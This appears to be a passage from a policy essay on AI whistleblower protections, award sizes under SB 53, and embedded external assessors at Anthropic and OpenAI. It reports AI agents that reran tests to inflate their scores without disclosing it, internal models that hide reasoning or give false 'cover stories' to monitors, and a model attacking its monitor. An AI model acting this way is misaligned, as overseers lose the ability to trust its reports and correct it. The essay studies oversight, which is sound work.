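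Bad research can also look complete. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents finished the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors gave the results scores of two and one out of six. Those authors knew the questions unusually well, and a regulator would struggle to find equally qualified reviewers for every tip.

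Small teams make it hard for a whistleblower to stay anonymous. Beri and Baker add that AI researchers form a tight-knit community, so she may lose friends as well as a job. Even without retaliation, an employee with $2 million in company shares would lose $200,000 if her tip lowered their value by 10%.

### Worried employees

Many employees are evidently worried enough to talk to someone. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released, and that some fear executives will put profits first. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, put it more strongly in Fortune (2026): "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

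OpenAI told Mills in reply that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

An employee's fear that a model is too dangerous to release matters, but it isn't yet a tip that a regulator could confirm. It is a prediction, and a company can honestly disagree with it. It becomes useful evidence if it conflicts with something the company filed. For example, an employee could point to a summary the company sent California that rates the risk from using a model internally as low, and to an earlier record from the company's own test team that nobody could contain the model.

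She would also have to choose the right recipient, because SB 53 doesn't protect a conversation with a journalist.

### Fewer human witnesses

As AI agents take over research, fewer people will be in a position to notice missing runs. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, although the company still considers humans central to the work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

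Suppose five human witnesses each have an independent 20% chance of reporting the dropped runs. If agents replace three of them, the chance of at least one tip falls from 67% to 36%. With a single human witness, it is 20%.

Agents leave detailed logs, which could make up for part of this loss. Epoch's staff could read both what the agents did and how they explained it. However, Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a false "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. An investigator should therefore rely mainly on records of actions, such as which jobs an agent started and which files it deleted. A false explanation doesn't change these records, but an agent with access to them could, so regulators could require developers to keep them for several years where agents can't edit them.

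Someone still has to read the logs. A large developer's agents may produce millions of pages, and an investigator can use a tip to decide which ones to open.

An AI system could also report problems itself, perhaps by writing to a compliance officer when it finds missing runs. Epoch's experiment gives reason to doubt that agents will report problems in their own work. Transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, but neither properly disclosed them in its write-up.

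A separate system that checks other agents' logs might do better, especially at simple tasks such as comparing two counts. But the company would still control it and could block its reports or retrain it to send fewer. It might also send thousands of false alarms. Regulators could treat its reports as leads for a person to check, but would be unwise to accept a lack of reports as evidence that nothing is wrong.

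### What an AI award would be worth

If California added awards to SB 53 at the SEC's rate of 10–30% of sanctions, the researcher would receive $100,000–300,000 if the company paid the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. But she would receive nothing if California also copied the SEC's threshold, which requires sanctions above $1 million.

| Sanctions collected | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|
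| $1 million (one maximum penalty) | $100,000, or nothing under the SEC's threshold | $300,000, or nothing under the SEC's threshold |
| $2 million (two maximum penalties) | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| $7 million (seven) | $700,000 | $2.1 million |
| $20 million (twenty) | $2 million | $6 million |

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI. Even if a whistleblower received 30% of the penalties, it would take seven maximum penalties to match that amount, and it is unclear how many violations a court would find in one misleading report.

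The table also assumes that the whistleblower is certain to be paid. Suppose the researcher has a 10% chance of an award, a 50% chance of losing $2 million, and values a clear conscience at $50,000. On the simple economic view of reporting, she would need an award above $9.5 million. If the award were 30% of the sanctions, the sanctions would have to exceed about $32 million.

Some researchers have far more to lose. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Hardly any award could match that, so a regulator would have to hope that such people report out of conscience.

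Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30% of the sanctions unless the sanctions are large enough for a lower percentage to suffice. A higher percentage would achieve little under SB 53, since even the whole of a $1 million penalty is only about half of what Kokotajlo risked, so the penalty would have to rise. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue for giving the European Commission misleading information, which would be about $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. An award of 10–30% of that fine would be $30–90 million, although most fines would presumably be well below the maximum.

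For now, the SEC is the more realistic source of a large award. Mills says Anthropic has gone public, so its employees could seek an award if a false safety report also misled shareholders. Sarbanes-Oxley should also protect them if they report suspected securities fraud.

### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing, agreed access inside an AI company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It explained that it can't publish all its safety evidence because some could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. It also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, which removes one of the pressures employees face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied the six METR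 employees with equipment and workspace.

METR's first results under such access were about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, and METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and explains which conclusions depended on redacted material. Readers therefore can't check much of METR's reasoning.

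METR also found a difference between a public report and its private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version included a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The discrepancy was fairly mild, since the public statement may have been accurate, but METR could reveal it without any employee risking their job.

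On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* distinguishes the pilot's terms from employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of Apollo's work.

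Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the October assessment | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
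| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

These assessors might find the 400 missing runs if they asked for a complete list, but someone who receives a selection of transcripts has no obvious reason to suspect that others exist unless the researcher gives them a hint. Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo could still look for the runs in the logs and, if OpenAI declined to attest, tell readers that it had declined.

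The researcher would take a risk, because the law probably doesn't protect a report to a private evaluator. The finding might not reach a regulator. If OpenAI and Transluce disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives Transluce's unredacted findings. If the test involved a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the public would not see the result.

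Assessors have a clear advantage in finding errors that no employee has noticed, because they can look for problems without waiting for a complaint. They can also work on models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

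Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. The claim that a model attacked its monitor in only 0.5% of runs would be ideal for this. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. Continuous access would make it harder for a company to hide problems before a visit.

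### Designing an AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a dedicated office for tips about AI. It would pay awards, accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and have enough staff to sort them. The law would ban retaliation, and the government could offer witness protection to people who receive violent threats. Companies might have to train employees about the office.

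*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers to get a regulator's approval before they train or release the most powerful models, and it also calls for stronger whistleblower protection. One of its main concerns is that a company might secretly use an unapproved model internally. Tips could work well against that, because many employees would probably know which model they were using.

Companies can reasonably object that employees might hand over trade secrets. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up competitors. But an employee could report the missing runs with only a test name, some dates and two numbers, without revealing model weights, source code or training methods. An office could ask people for that kind of information first, then use its own legal powers to collect anything sensitive. Its staff could also read evidence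 that a company has good reason to keep from the public.

Security is a more difficult objection, since the office would hold whistleblowers' names and perhaps details of dangerous capabilities. Foreign governments and criminals would have reason to break in. Beri and Baker want the office to take strong cybersecurity measures, and *Certified Safe* calls for checks on the regulator's personnel. The office could reduce the damage from a breach by leaving most technical evidence on the company's premises and examining it there.

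False alarms would be common, partly because honest researchers disagree about what counts as a good test. Fining companies whenever one expert disliked their methods would weaken their incentive to be careful. The office should therefore reserve penalties for claims it can prove false or misleading and pass disputes about research design to independent experts. The advice service that Beri and Baker propose would also help. An adviser could tell the researcher that "I would have designed the test differently" is unlikely to show a violation, but that a message ordering her to leave out 17 bad results might.

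Beri and Baker also warn that very generous awards introduced all at once could give companies an argument against audits. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, companies could respond by cooperating less with assessors. Beri and Baker suggest gradually expanding the range of laws a program covers. False statements in published risk reports would be a sensible place to start, since California already prohibits many of them and investigators can often check them against the company's own records.
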